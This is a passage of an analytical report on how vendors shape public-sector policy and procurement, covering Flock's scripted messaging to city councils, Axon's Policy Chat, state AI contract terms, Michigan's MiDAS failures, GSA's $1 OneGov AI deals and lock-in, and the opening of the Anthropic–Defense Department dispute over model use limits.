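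404 Media's *Own the Narrative* described the guide as leaked, but Flock Safety had advertised it on its website since July 23, in *How to Speak to City Councils About Public Safety Technology* (2026). Sarah Hamid of the EFF told 404 Media that Flock was "scripting the public case" for its own product, and that city staff are rarely in a position to challenge the vendor's facts. Some of the advice, such as publishing policies and showing how audits work, would help any council. The early private meetings are more worrying, because council members may hear Flock's argument from their own police before residents have a chance to speak.

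Flock seems to have learned from its customer in Oakland. The city council voted 7–1 for 293 Flock cameras in December 2025, after officials had demonstrated audit logs and independent reviews. The vote came five months before the webinar, which Oakland's police say they did not attend. The guide therefore doesn't prove that Flock scripted the successes it describes.

Flock's account of Richmond, California, is more selective. According to Richmondside (2026), the police chief shut off the cameras in late 2025 after discovering a "national lookup" tool that let outside agencies search the city's data, possibly in breach of the city's sanctuary laws. The council voted 4–3 in March to turn the cameras back on. Flock credits the police for presenting local results, including 274 arrests, and for showing that the system was accountable. It leaves out that it faces a $290,000 fine under the new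 contract for an unauthorised breach of the city's plate data. It also leaves out the dissenters Sue Wilson, who thought the chief was "cherry-picking" crime figures, and Doria Robinson, who found it offensive that Flock had not told a sanctuary city about the search tool.

Police who rely on a supplier's script can repeat claims they cannot check. In the guide, a Flock executive answers questions about data sharing by saying that each agency controls its own data and that participation is opt-in. But in March 2026, Flock Safety acknowledged in *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026) that some California agencies' cameras had been inadvertently open to police in other states during 2025.

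The clearest record of a supplier writing a public body's answers comes from Virginia. In March 2026 a resident asked the police at the College of William & Mary how they shared data from their Flock cameras. The chief, Don Butler, asked Flock, saying he wanted to tell people "correctly". *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* (Falayi, 2026) reports that a Flock vice president replied several days later with scripted questions and answers and suggested that Butler "forward this email as-is". A college spokesperson said the exchange was standard because Flock's experts know the technology best. That would be a good reason to ask Flock, but the scripted answers did not directly address Butler's question.

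Other records suggest that this was routine. Flock sent identical crisis-response emails to two police departments in Connecticut, according to Inside Investigator. In Bel Aire, Kansas, a document prepared for the city council has answers to likely objections, including a promise that good policies protect "us and our customers". Flock presumably wrote that, since a police department doesn't have customers. The City of Boulder refers residents who want detailed information about Draft One to Axon's website.

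### Lobbying, advisers and former officers

Lexipol also campaigned against a 2019 California bill to let police use force only when necessary. Eagly and Schwartz found that the company's leaders later claimed to have been instrumental in adding language that made the law less restrictive. They had reason to overstate their role to impress customers. After the law passed, Lexipol told its customers that they could keep following the older standard. That advice may have mattered more than the added language, since Lexipol was writing the manuals that most California agencies would use to apply the law.

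That dispute was about the use of force, so it doesn't show whether camera makers have had similar success with surveillance ordinances or body-camera bills. Flock has at least employed people for such work. 404 Media interviewed a former Flock government affairs manager who regularly promoted the company's products at cities' public meetings.

Suppliers also seek advice on their own rules. Axon set up an AI ethics board of outside experts, but nine of its members resigned in June 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools. They said in a joint statement that a majority of the board had already advised against even a limited trial of such drones with police. Axon paused the project. The board could embarrass the company but not overrule it, and it advised Axon rather than the councils and police departments that would decide whether to buy the drones.

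Many of the people who write policies and advice for police are former officers. Praet and Gordon Graham, who both helped found Lexipol, are former officers. The company's writers include former chiefs, captains and prosecutors, according to Police1, a news site that Lexipol owns. Jamie Hudson, the Flock strategist who advises police not to argue about mass surveillance, spent decades in law enforcement. People with this background know what a patrol officer can realistically do, and police chiefs are more likely to trust them. They may also share their customers' view of which rules are reasonable. None of these examples shows an official favouring a supplier in the hope of a job.

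### Policy Chat and the reading of rules

A supplier can affect a rule even when the agency has written all of it. Axon's Policy Chat, introduced in Axon's *AI Era Plan Q2 2025 Update* (2025), answers officers' questions about their own department's policies. The agency uploads its manual. When an officer asks a question, the software searches the manual for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes a short answer with a link to the source. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented answers less likely because the model is given the manual's text.

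Officers can type a question or ask it aloud, including through their body cameras. One question Axon suggests is about the agency's policy on asking for identification from someone filming an officer in public. According to Axon's *Policy Chat* page, the answers "simplify complex policy language" to reduce the risk that officers will misinterpret it, though simplifying a rule requires deciding which parts matter.

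Suppose a manual covers filming in one chapter and the grounds for demanding identification in another. If the search finds only the first, the answer could omit that the officer needs a reason to suspect a crime. The answer could also change "should" to "must" in a rule about warning someone before taking a certain step. Praet's dispute with the national police organisations was about this kind of word. In both cases, the officer would follow a rule that differs from the written policy. Axon could also change the answers by updating its search or its model, without anyone in the department changing the manual.

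The link to the original text is a safeguard for an officer at a desk, but it's less useful to one who hears the answer through a body camera while talking to the person who is filming. The ACLU notes that Axon promises instant answers but warns officers to "always verify with the official policy source". It asks who would be responsible if an officer broke a policy because of an AI error. It also worries that Axon gains access to manuals that some departments keep from the public, and quotes a former police commander who fears that officers will skip their training if they can ask the AI instead. Still, the ACLU considers Policy Chat less troubling than AI-written reports.

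Axon's tool should be compared with what officers do now. Some manuals run to more than a thousand pages, and an officer who can't find the right rule will guess or ask a sergeant, who may also be wrong. But a sergeant's mistake usually affects one shift, while a flaw in the software could give every officer the same wrong answer. Motorola Solutions' *Assist Chat* also answers questions from an agency's documents, and can connect to the agency's policy management software.

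A department could test either product by asking it the fifty questions its officers ask most, having a lawyer grade the answers, and repeating the test after every major update. A large city could manage this, but a small department that bought its manual because it had no lawyer would have trouble doing it even once.

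## What state and local AI contracts say and leave out

A police department too small to test Policy Chat itself could use its contract to require Axon to test it or to give an outsider the right to do so. AI contracts seldom seem to include such terms. Kim and Kesari (2026) divided 215 state AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida into 3,771 provisions and sorted them by subject in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists.

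| Subject | Examples | Share of provisions | Average per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate | Force majeure, indemnification | 77% | 13.5 |
| Transparency | Audit rights, duties to report | 5.3% | 0.9 |
| Cybersecurity | Encryption, breach notification, access controls | 3.0% | 0.5 |
| Fairness and accountability | Non-discrimination, bias testing | 2.4% | 0.4 |

The averages follow from the shares and the number of contracts. Force majeure clauses excuse a party that can't perform because of an event such as a natural disaster, and indemnification clauses specify who pays if a third party sues. Kim and Kesari do not describe the remaining 12% of provisions.

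### How far the count goes

These averages don't show how the provisions are spread across contracts. An average of 0.9 could mean that nearly every contract has one transparency provision, or that a fifth of the contracts have four or five each and the rest have none. The percentages also depend on how long the contracts are. One strong audit clause makes up 10% of a contract with ten clauses and 1% of a contract with a hundred, but it gives the buyer the same right in both.

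The contracts contain only about 90 provisions on fairness and accountability, so even if each one is in a different contract, more than half of the contracts have none.

Even fewer of these clauses could concern AI. A non-discrimination clause may cover only the supplier's hiring, not how its software treats people, and an audit right may cover only invoices. The labels can also make a contract look weaker than it is. Indemnification is labeled boilerplate, but it can determine whether a supplier pays when someone sues a city over a biased system. A missing clause also matters less if a statute already imposes the duty, as California law does for keeping the first drafts of AI-written police reports.

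Kim and Kesari call this ongoing research. They found more than 1,000 AI contracts in the three states, but they do not explain in the memo how they chose the 215, who or what classified the provisions, or how they handled borderline cases. The exact percentages may therefore change, but fairness clauses could be common only if the classification was badly wrong.

### One text for dozens of states

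The best-known collection of such contracts comes from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023) describes how EPIC compiled 621 state contracts for AI and automated decision-making. EPIC sent records requests to agencies in 27 states and the District of Columbia, then searched contracting databases for all 50 states. Of the 47 agencies it lists, 21 provided no relevant documents. EPIC defined AI broadly enough to include simple programs that check an application against fixed rules.

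Kim and Kesari calculate that more than four in five of these contracts went through NASPO ValuePoint, the cooperative purchasing arm of the National Association of State Procurement Officials, and that the average contract lasted seven years.

Many entries in the dataset can share one negotiated text. For Alabama, for example, EPIC lists three LexisNexis products separately, all available through cooperative purchasing. A few long master agreements may therefore account for much of the seven-year average. An entry also doesn't prove that a state used the product. Several cooperative agreements had no fixed price, so EPIC estimated what each would cost if every participating state bought everything the vendor offered.

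Cooperative purchasing also looks less dominant by dollar value. Fergusson puts it at more than $184 million, about a quarter of an estimated total of $720 million. Deloitte, a consulting firm, made more than $410 million selling its unemployment system to at least eight states that used emergency exemptions to skip competitive bidding during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Under NASPO ValuePoint, one state runs a competition and negotiates a master agreement with each winner. Other states join by signing a participating addendum. Their agencies, cities and universities can then order from the supplier's catalogue. Each public body makes its own purchases, following its own procedures and approval limits.

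Utah led the current round for cloud services and software, with Arizona, Missouri, Nevada, Washington and Wisconsin on its team. According to NASPO ValuePoint's *Cloud and Software Solutions*, 290 suppliers submitted proposals and 58 won places, including Deloitte, IBM and several resellers of other companies' software. States can choose among the winners. Arkansas used an earlier round to buy from six suppliers and did not require its agencies to use those contracts, according to its *State Contracts* page.

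Utah's team evaluated 271 proposals and rejected 213, so Fergusson overstates the problem in complaining that this method can place hundreds of AI systems in state agencies without competitive bids. But the suppliers were competing for a place in a catalogue, and nobody had to compare how well two fraud detectors worked on one state's applicants.

The terms can also last a decade. A supplier's *State Contracts* page dates its previous NASPO cloud agreement from September 2016 to September 2026. The new agreements run until September 2036. They began with a request for proposals that Utah published in November 2024, so a city buying AI in 2035 could rely on terms that originated more than ten years earlier.

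Kim and Kesari accept that buying together saves administrative work and can increase states' bargaining power. If Utah's team won a good audit clause, dozens of states could get it without negotiating. States also inherit gaps in the master agreement just as easily. A state can add its own terms when it joins the agreement, but it has to notice a gap before it can fill it, and Johnson and colleagues found that cities often don't renegotiate.

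### Clauses that favour the supplier

Fergusson explains that most government contracts can change only if both sides agree. That protection is weaker if a contract refers to terms on the supplier's website instead of including them. If the contract adopts whatever version is currently online, the supplier can change the agency's obligations by editing the page. Cities are especially exposed in small purchases, where they accept the supplier's terms unchanged.

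A supplier may also keep the right to change the product, as Axon does with its AI Era Plan. A company with thousands of customers has good reason to offer one product and one set of terms, since it could hardly fix a security flaw if every police department had to approve the update. But that right also lets the company add a function that the agency never considered when it signed the contract.

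Data clauses often protect what an agency puts into a system better than what comes out of it. The NASPO master agreement covering Aisera, which sells AI chatbots to states, bars the supplier from accessing an agency's data except in four situations, such as "in the course of data center operations" or at the agency's written request. Fergusson considers this protection strong within its scope. But an AI system also produces new information, such as a prediction that someone applying for benefits is committing fraud, and the clause does not clearly cover it. Illinois's contract with Thomson Reuters has broader wording, giving the state "sole and exclusive ownership" of whatever the supplier creates under the contract, unless the two agree otherwise in writing.

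The distinction also matters to police, as the New York Police Department found when it tried to take its analysis out of Palantir's software. Vendors may also want to reuse the data an agency enters. Three people Johnson and colleagues interviewed described vendors that would not let a city keep its data out of AI training.

An agency may be unable to test a product because it buys a service and never receives the software. The housing authority in Washington, D.C., pays RentGrow to screen prospective tenants, at $5 for a credit check, $18 for a criminal search, $3 for records of disputes with landlords and $1 for rental payment history. Fergusson notes that the authority has no direct access to the process behind the reports, so it could not easily investigate whether they were biased. It could still compare a sample of reports with court records, which would reveal a conviction attributed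 to the wrong person but might not explain why the software made that match.

Fergusson prefers arrangements like Arizona's for its benefits system. The state's contract with Accenture requires the system to run in the state's own cloud account and the company to maintain a version that officials can train on. This gives the state more control but requires staff who know how to use that control, and many agencies buy a service because they lack such staff.

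Suppliers also use trade-secret claims to keep information from the public. When EPIC asked Illinois about software that detects unemployment fraud, the state withheld several documents as "proprietary and confidential". In a criminal case in Wisconsin, Eric Loomis challenged a court's use of COMPAS, a program from Northpointe that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The state's supreme court ruled against Loomis in 2016 because the sentencing court had considered other factors too. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, the federal government argued against it partly because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender", which was a result of the secrecy Loomis was objecting to.

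Courts don't always accept this. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, lawyers from the ACLU of Idaho persuaded a federal court that the constitutional right to due process required disclosure of information about how an assessment tool worked. A contract can't take that right away from the people the software assesses, but they may have to sue to learn how it works.

### Michigan's unemployment system

In 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency hired Fast Enterprises to build and run the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which processed claims and looked for fraud. MiDAS flagged applicants for fraud if they left a field blank. It also miscalculated income by using an applicant's entire income instead of individual paychecks. People who tried to dispute an accusation received a questionnaire already filled in with answers that would get them flagged again.

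Published figures for MiDAS's false accusations and its price vary. Kim and Kesari write that MiDAS wrongly accused more than 34,000 people between 2013 and 2015, but later in the same memo they give the number as 40,000, and Fergusson gives more than 40,000. One possible explanation is that MiDAS made about 40,000 accusations and 34,000 of them were false, an error rate of 85%. The 93% error rate that Kim and Kesari mention would then have to come from a different set of cases. They also give two prices for the contract, $47 million and $52 million. Fergusson gives $47 million, which also fits Kim and Kesari's total of just over $125 million for MiDAS and its replacement.

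That replacement is Deloitte's uFACTS, which Michigan chose in 2022 at a projected cost of $78 million over ten years. The state also paid $20 million to settle a class action over MiDAS. Kim and Kesari argue that agencies often react to a failure by signing a longer contract with a better-known company. Michigan fits that pattern, but one state can't show how common the pattern is.

They also argue that neither contract had meaningful terms on algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits, and that such terms could have exposed the errors sooner. Both contracts did include some inspection rights. The MiDAS contract let the state carry out, at its own expense, an "on-site audit of Contractor's data privacy and information security program". Such an audit could have found the data secure without detecting that the software was falsely accusing thousands of people.

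The Deloitte contract goes further by requiring the company to deposit the source code with an escrow agent, a third party that holds it for safekeeping. At the state's request and expense, the agent can compare the code with the software in use and check that the deposited material is complete and accurate, though this doesn't show that the software's decisions are right. Fergusson sees the arrangement as a step towards better audits. An expert reading the code could find an error like the faulty rule in MiDAS's income calculation. A machine-learning model is harder to check this way because its behaviour depends largely on what it learned from its training data.

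Michigan could probably have discovered the problem without an audit right. The agency was responsible for the fraud decisions, and its staff could have checked a hundred accusations against the applicants' files before sending any out. Fergusson recommends that contracts require human review, which would have made such checks routine. A better contract might still have helped by making the supplier prove its error rate before the system went live, but only if the agency read the results and was willing to delay the launch.

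*Fairness Theatre* argues that technical complexity and restricted access often make audit rights unworkable, even when they appear strong in a contract. A state may have the right to inspect a model but no one who can interpret it, or an auditor may be allowed to see the documents but not run the system. Counting audit clauses can't distinguish these cases from rights that agencies actually use.

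### Asking suppliers for more

Two interview studies help explain what the contracts include and omit. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 city employees between December 2023 and June 2024. All seven cities had standard contract terms for IT purchases, covering matters such as data security and ownership. Three cities had changed their procurement practices specifically for AI, and others planned to.

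Vendors often refused to answer questions. Three interviewees asked how accurate a system was for different demographic groups, and the vendors declined to say. Two could not find out whether a vendor would train its models on their city's data. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed a maximum of five support calls.

The interviewees disagreed about who should check that a product works. Four had evaluated AI systems themselves, while seven thought monitoring and audits were the supplier's job. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detector was still effective, but the company didn't provide an evaluation or explain how to do one, so staff created their own measures. Some employees liked evaluating products independently, because a supplier has little reason to publish a bad result. Others doubted that they had the skills or the time. If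 a contract doesn't assign evaluation to either side, each can assume that the other is doing it.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* draws on interviews with nine people from AI vendors and ten from public bodies, and on 39 completed copies of the GovAI Coalition's factsheet. The factsheet has 23 questions for vendors on matters such as training data and performance. Two researchers scored the answers on a three-point scale. Sixteen factsheets got the top score for explaining what the product was for and where it might not work, but 21 contained no performance results. Of those, 18 mentioned a way to measure performance without giving a number. Other vendors gave a number that was hard to interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

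The factsheets are voluntary and mostly public, so vendors treat them partly as advertising. Vendors also have understandable reasons to withhold information. One warned that a competitor could use public-records laws to get anything a company tells an agency. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Some couldn't have answered fully because they build on other companies' models and don't know what data went into them. A small vendor may therefore be unable to meet a contract's requirement to disclose training data unless the company that made the underlying model has to supply the information too.

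The researchers who studied the factsheets suggest that agencies use them to start a conversation with vendors. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through "mandatory human review", for instance, the agency can ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. But the agency also needs to be able to act on a bad answer. Johnson and colleagues describe an IT director they call Rebecca, in a city where every AI purchase must pass a review. Rebecca turned down a product because its vendor said that basic information about the model's performance was proprietary. Reviewers in other cities could not block purchases, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

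## Frontier models at one dollar: promotional prices and dependence

An official who doubts an AI product will find it harder to block if it costs almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other federal agencies to buy from, announced that an agency could get ChatGPT Enterprise for all its staff for $1 a year. Within about two weeks it announced the same price for Anthropic's Claude and $0.47 for Google's Gemini. All three run on frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. The deals are part of OneGov, a programme GSA started in April 2025 so the government could negotiate for software as one customer.

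ChatGPT Enterprise had cost agencies $191 per user a year. A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 and would now pay $1 for all of them. xAI and Perplexity soon undercut that price, with xAI charging $0.42 per agency for Grok and Perplexity $0.25 for its AI search engine.

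### What the dollar covered

The ChatGPT offer included training and 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models, according to GSA (2025). Anthropic offered two versions of Claude. According to a purchase guide from Carahsoft, the reseller GSA used for both deals, one can connect to Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, and the other can handle sensitive unclassified data, including law enforcement records.

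Agencies still had to pay to connect the models to their systems. Mike Horton, the Department of Transportation's acting chief AI officer until November 2025, would have liked the deals if the companies had covered that cost. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, pointed out in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* (2026) that an agency paying full price for a licence would have had the same cost. But an agency that would never have paid full price now has an integration bill because of the $1 offer, and it loses most of that money if it stops using the model.

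The offer may also have covered less than it seemed to. Nicolas Chaillan, whose company Ask Sage sells AI software to government, said in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the $1 price covered only the user interface, and that agencies would pay the regular fees to use the secure versions of the models.

Agencies took up the offers quickly. Birgit Smeltzer, a GSA director, said in May 2026 that they had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people. It is less clear how many of those people used them. An OpenAI spokesperson said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) that the company had over a million users in federal, state and local government. A month later, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) that more than a million government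 employees had access, which doesn't mean that they all used it. Anthropic says weekly users of Claude for Government grew about eightfold between February and October 2026, but gives no starting number.

### How a cheap year could become expensive

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, explained in a March 2026 article how such an offer could cost the government later. A nominal price makes a purchase seem low-risk, so agencies adopt the tool before anyone has worked out its long-term cost. Staff then build it into their work, and the agency lets its alternatives lapse. When the promotion ends, leaving means what Tillipman calls "the disruption of unwinding months of institutional dependency". The supplier knows this, so the agency bargains from a weaker position than before it signed.

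Tillipman accepts that the deals may not create traditional technical lock-in. An agency leaving a chatbot may have very little data to move, unlike a police department leaving its body-camera supplier, which has years of footage. The concern is behavioral dependence, lock-in that comes from staff habits and workflows rather than from data formats or contract terms. Tillipman told a webinar in August 2026 that most people stay with whatever they have because moving is such a pain, and said "I would weep" at having to delete a Claude account with projects in it. Under the switching condition described earlier, a nearly free year makes switching harder before the agency has agreed on a price.

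This dependence varies with the work. Someone who uses a chatbot to shorten emails could change products in an afternoon, because chatbots all take instructions in plain language. An office that has connected a model to its records and spent months testing instructions for it would have far more to redo.

Staff may also keep using AI after their agency cancels a tool. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not approved. If staff would paste their work into personal accounts after a cancellation, the agency has a security reason to renew, and the supplier can count on that.

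### The buying-in rule

Tillipman draws on section 3.501 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The section defines "buying-in" as offering a price below expected cost while planning to recover the loss later. A supplier might recover it by raising the contract amount after it wins, or by getting follow-on contracts at artificially high prices.

The rule allows low offers but tells contracting officers to prevent suppliers from recovering such losses, and to seek a price commitment that covers as much of the programme as practical. They can do this with, for instance, a multiyear contract or options to buy more at prices agreed in advance.

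A price of $1 can't have covered the cost of serving thousands of people for a year, so the deals easily meet the first part of the definition. The second part depends on what the companies expected, which is harder to prove. A company might give away a year's service in the hope of winning customers at ordinary prices rather than artificially high ones. Officials also have to stop a supplier from recovering its losses through follow-on contracts only when they analyse its costs, and for commercial software they usually compare market prices instead. The rule is therefore more useful as a warning about the deals than as grounds for cancelling them.

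Its advice about price commitments fits the deals better. The deals set a price for a limited period, and most of the companies did not publish what they would charge afterward. As late as August 2026, Carahsoft said on its Gemini page only that customers would have to renew at a per-user price. On its ChatGPT page, it said that pricing would be tiered by number of users. The next month OpenAI announced that it would charge governments for usage and waive the per-user fee, so an agency that had planned its budget around those tiers had to redo it.

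Tillipman recommends that GSA let companies into OneGov only if they disclose their long-term terms, and that contracts include binding prices for the period after the promotion. Tillipman also recommends that agencies limit their pilots and track how dependent they are becoming.

### Ask Sage's protests

Ask Sage challenged the OpenAI and Anthropic deals on August 15, 2025, at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about how federal agencies award contracts. Ask Sage argued that selling unlimited licences for $1 was inconsistent with commercial practice, risked locking agencies in and would hinder later competition. It also objected that ChatGPT Enterprise lacked a federal security authorisation. OpenAI obtained one at the lowest level in early 2026.

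The GAO dismissed the OpenAI protest on December 18, 2025, without considering whether the price was lawful, because it does not normally review changes to existing contracts. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that GSA had changed a price in an existing contract instead of awarding a new one. That contract was with Carahsoft, which also sells products from more than 300 other companies.

The GAO makes an exception if a change goes beyond the contract's original scope, because the agency should then have held a new competition. But only an actual or prospective bidder for the contract can raise that argument. Ask Sage sells its own products through Carahsoft, so the GAO treated it as a supplier to the bidder. In a separate decision the same day, the GAO dismissed Ask Sage's protest against the Anthropic deal for the same reasons. Ask Sage had also filed a third protest, against the Gemini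 deal, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

Ask Sage had a commercial interest in stopping rivals from selling at $1, but its argument about lock-in may be right. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) quotes Chaillan blaming "exploitative loopholes" for the dismissal. Whether or not "exploitative" is fair, GSA could make a nearly free product available across the federal government by editing a price list, and a competitor in the same catalogue had no standing to challenge it at the GAO.

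### What replaced the dollar

Two of the five companies had ended their nominal prices by November 25, 2026, when GSA last updated its price list, *Buy SI*. (GSA now calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence".) OpenAI and Anthropic charge by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes.

| Product | Price | Lasts until | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
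| Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a minimum purchase. OpenAI also waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user a month. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI must also share data on usage and savings, and there will be a checkpoint after one year. These terms should help GSA in the next negotiation.

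Everyone expected prices to rise above a dollar, so the rise alone does little to confirm Tillipman's argument. A stronger test would be whether agencies got worse terms than they would have without the year of promotional prices, but nobody can observe that comparison. A 50% discount with no minimum suggests that GSA still had some bargaining power. Google has also extended its offer, first to November 15 and then to February 2027, which gives agencies an alternative for now.

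However, GSA has fixed a percentage discount, not a price. The value of the discount depends on list prices, which the companies set, and Bot Mutiny notes that GSA's documents don't give a price per token or identify the list price. The OpenAI deal includes "most-favored pricing protections", but such clauses generally guarantee a customer terms at least as good as comparable customers get, so they may not help if prices rise for everyone. The new deals still come closer than the old ones to the commitment that the buying-in rule recommends, because agencies at least know their discount for more than two years.

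Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that the company's discounts will save the government $1 billion. If those savings come only from the 40% discount, the estimate implies that public bodies would pay $1.5 billion for Claude services worth $2.5 billion at list prices. The company doesn't say how long that would take.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency has 1,000 employees who use AI. Most use it lightly, at a cost of $5 a month each at list prices, while heavy users, such as programmers, cost $200 a month each. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic have the same list price for the same work. The agency's yearly bill, which used to be $1, would be:

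| Heavy users | List price | With 50% off (ChatGPT) | With 40% off (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $30,000 | $36,000 |
| 100 | $294,000 | $147,000 | $176,400 |
| 200 | $528,000 | $264,000 | $316,800 |

Before the promotion, 1,000 ChatGPT licences cost $191,000. The agency would pay less than that for either product with 100 heavy users and more with 200, although neither company had raised its prices. Without the waiver, the licence fee would add $180,000 a year to the ChatGPT bill.

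In the middle row, a tenth of the staff account for about four-fifths of the cost. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, has warned private companies about this pattern. Gartner, another research firm, says customers struggle to predict their bills because suppliers reveal too little about how they count tokens. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) applies both warnings to federal agencies. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports, and OpenAI has promised them spending controls and usage estimates.

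Usage fees have an advantage for agencies too. An agency with no minimum commitment can immediately pay less by moving some of its work to a cheaper model, without cancelling anything. Moving the same work would not reduce the cost of a fixed annual licence.

### Two signs of dependence

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) provides the best evidence so far for Tillipman's prediction. It gave its staff Claude in December 2025. On October 19, 2026, twelve days before the extended $1 offer was due to end, HHS announced that it planned to award Anthropic an interim contract without competition. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026) reports that the department needed chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis and administrative controls. HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs because the requirement was "continuity of the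 existing Claude deployment".

By that reasoning, any product an agency has already installed becomes the only one that qualifies. Tillipman told Alder that the notice appeared to be an admission of dependence, and that wanting to avoid switching was "not a normal justification" for skipping competition. HHS had been the first agency to accept OpenAI's $1 offer, so it had experience with at least one rival product.

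HHS officials may simply have feared that their staff would lose access on November 1, since GSA didn't announce its new Claude agreement until eight days after the notice. The department also said it would later hold a competition for AI services with several winners. If Claude keeps its position in that competition on price and quality, the interim contract will have mattered little.

The Food and Drug Administration, part of the same department, has shown that switching is possible. Earlier in 2026 it began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini, after the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Alder doesn't report what the move cost.

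The other sign is an older case that the news organisation ProPublica compared with the OneGov deals in April 2026. In 2021, after the White House asked technology companies for help against hackers, Microsoft offered federal agencies free security upgrades for a limited time, along with consultants to install them. Agencies that accepted then had to pay for subscriptions or go through the trouble of replacing security systems that were already running, as ProPublica had reported in 2024. Former employees said Microsoft had expected most to pay. The company said its only aim had been to meet an urgent government request.

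Security software is tied into every account and device in an agency, so it is probably harder to remove than a chatbot. That difference shrinks as agencies connect AI models to their files and email.

### The government's case

GSA mainly argues that the deals save money. According to GSA (2026), OneGov has saved about $1.68 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI agreements that cover roughly 3.5 million federal employees. GSA doesn't explain how it calculated these figures. The AI savings come to $400 per employee, about twice the old yearly price of ChatGPT Enterprise, so GSA may have counted the full price of every licence. If it did, much of the saving is on products that agencies would not otherwise have bought.

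Its other arguments don't depend on that figure. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, says agencies wanted to try AI before committing to a long purchasing process. A one-year trial for $1 lets an agency find out cheaply if a product isn't useful. Stanton also argues that separate purchases weaken the government's position, because each agency ends up with its own prices and terms. Patrick Newbold, the chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, asked whether it was better to have 50 agencies negotiate for similar services or one negotiate for all of them.

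Having several suppliers also weakens Tillipman's argument. An agency that has tried ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for less than $3 knows how they compare and can threaten to leave any of them. It has that advantage only if it keeps more than one in use, because an agency that gave everyone the same chatbot has little experience with the competitors.

GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try models from several companies. It could reduce behavioral dependence, because employees who get used to GSA's interface can keep it when the model behind it changes. *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025) describes the platform's launch in August 2025 as a free service. GSA now charges a platform fee and passes on the cost of using the models. That is a reasonable way to fund a service, but an agency comparing prices in November 2026 would have found Gemini, at 47 cents, cheaper than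 the platform that makes suppliers easier to replace.

### States, cities and agency rules

The new ChatGPT and Claude deals are open to state and local governments, which could not use the original $1 offers. OpenAI estimates that about 23 million public workers are eligible. A small city gets a discount it could hardly have negotiated alone, along with terms written mainly for federal buyers, which it may well accept unchanged. Because neither product has a licence fee or minimum order, a city department could also start using one without spending enough to trigger a purchasing review. There is no evidence yet of how many cities have done so.

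There is also no evidence that the promotional prices have changed any agency's use policy. The documented effects are on adoption, spending and, at HHS, the decision to postpone a competition. The postponement comes closest to an effect on rules, because dependence on a product seems to have influenced how the department applied the requirement to compete. But the requirement itself did not change, and nobody has shown that Anthropic asked for the exception.

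Usage fees could affect policies in a more mundane way. An agency that caps its spending has to decide which employees may use the expensive models and for what work. The agency would make this rule to stay within its own budget, but the supplier's prices would determine how strict the rule had to be.

GSA leaves decisions about data use and deployment to each agency. A person involved in vendors' talks with GSA told FedScoop that nobody from GSA acts as a "hall monitor" once an agency starts using a product. Horton worried this arrangement would make it unclear who enforces the contract, since GSA negotiates the terms and another agency is bound by them. Lawrence Hale, a GSA official, replied that GSA settles prices, terms and accountability in advance and that agencies still deal directly with the companies.

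## Who decides what government may do with a model

GSA's deals settled what agencies pay for Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, have a separate dispute over what the government may do with a model it has paid for. Most suppliers in the earlier cases wanted agencies to use their products more or disclose less about them, but Anthropic wanted the military to promise not to use Claude in two particular ways. The department declared the company a security risk, and the two sides were still in court in November 2026.

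### Three ways to limit a model

A supplier can restrict the use of its model through the contract, filters around the model, or training. A contract term is only a promise by the customer, so the model may still carry out a forbidden task, and the supplier cannot react until it learns of the breach. A filter is separate software that checks requests or answers and can flag or block them. Whoever runs the filter can change it without changing the model. Training makes the model itself refuse some requests. These refusals remain wherever a customer installs the model, and with a model like Claude, the supplier can change them only by supplying a new version.

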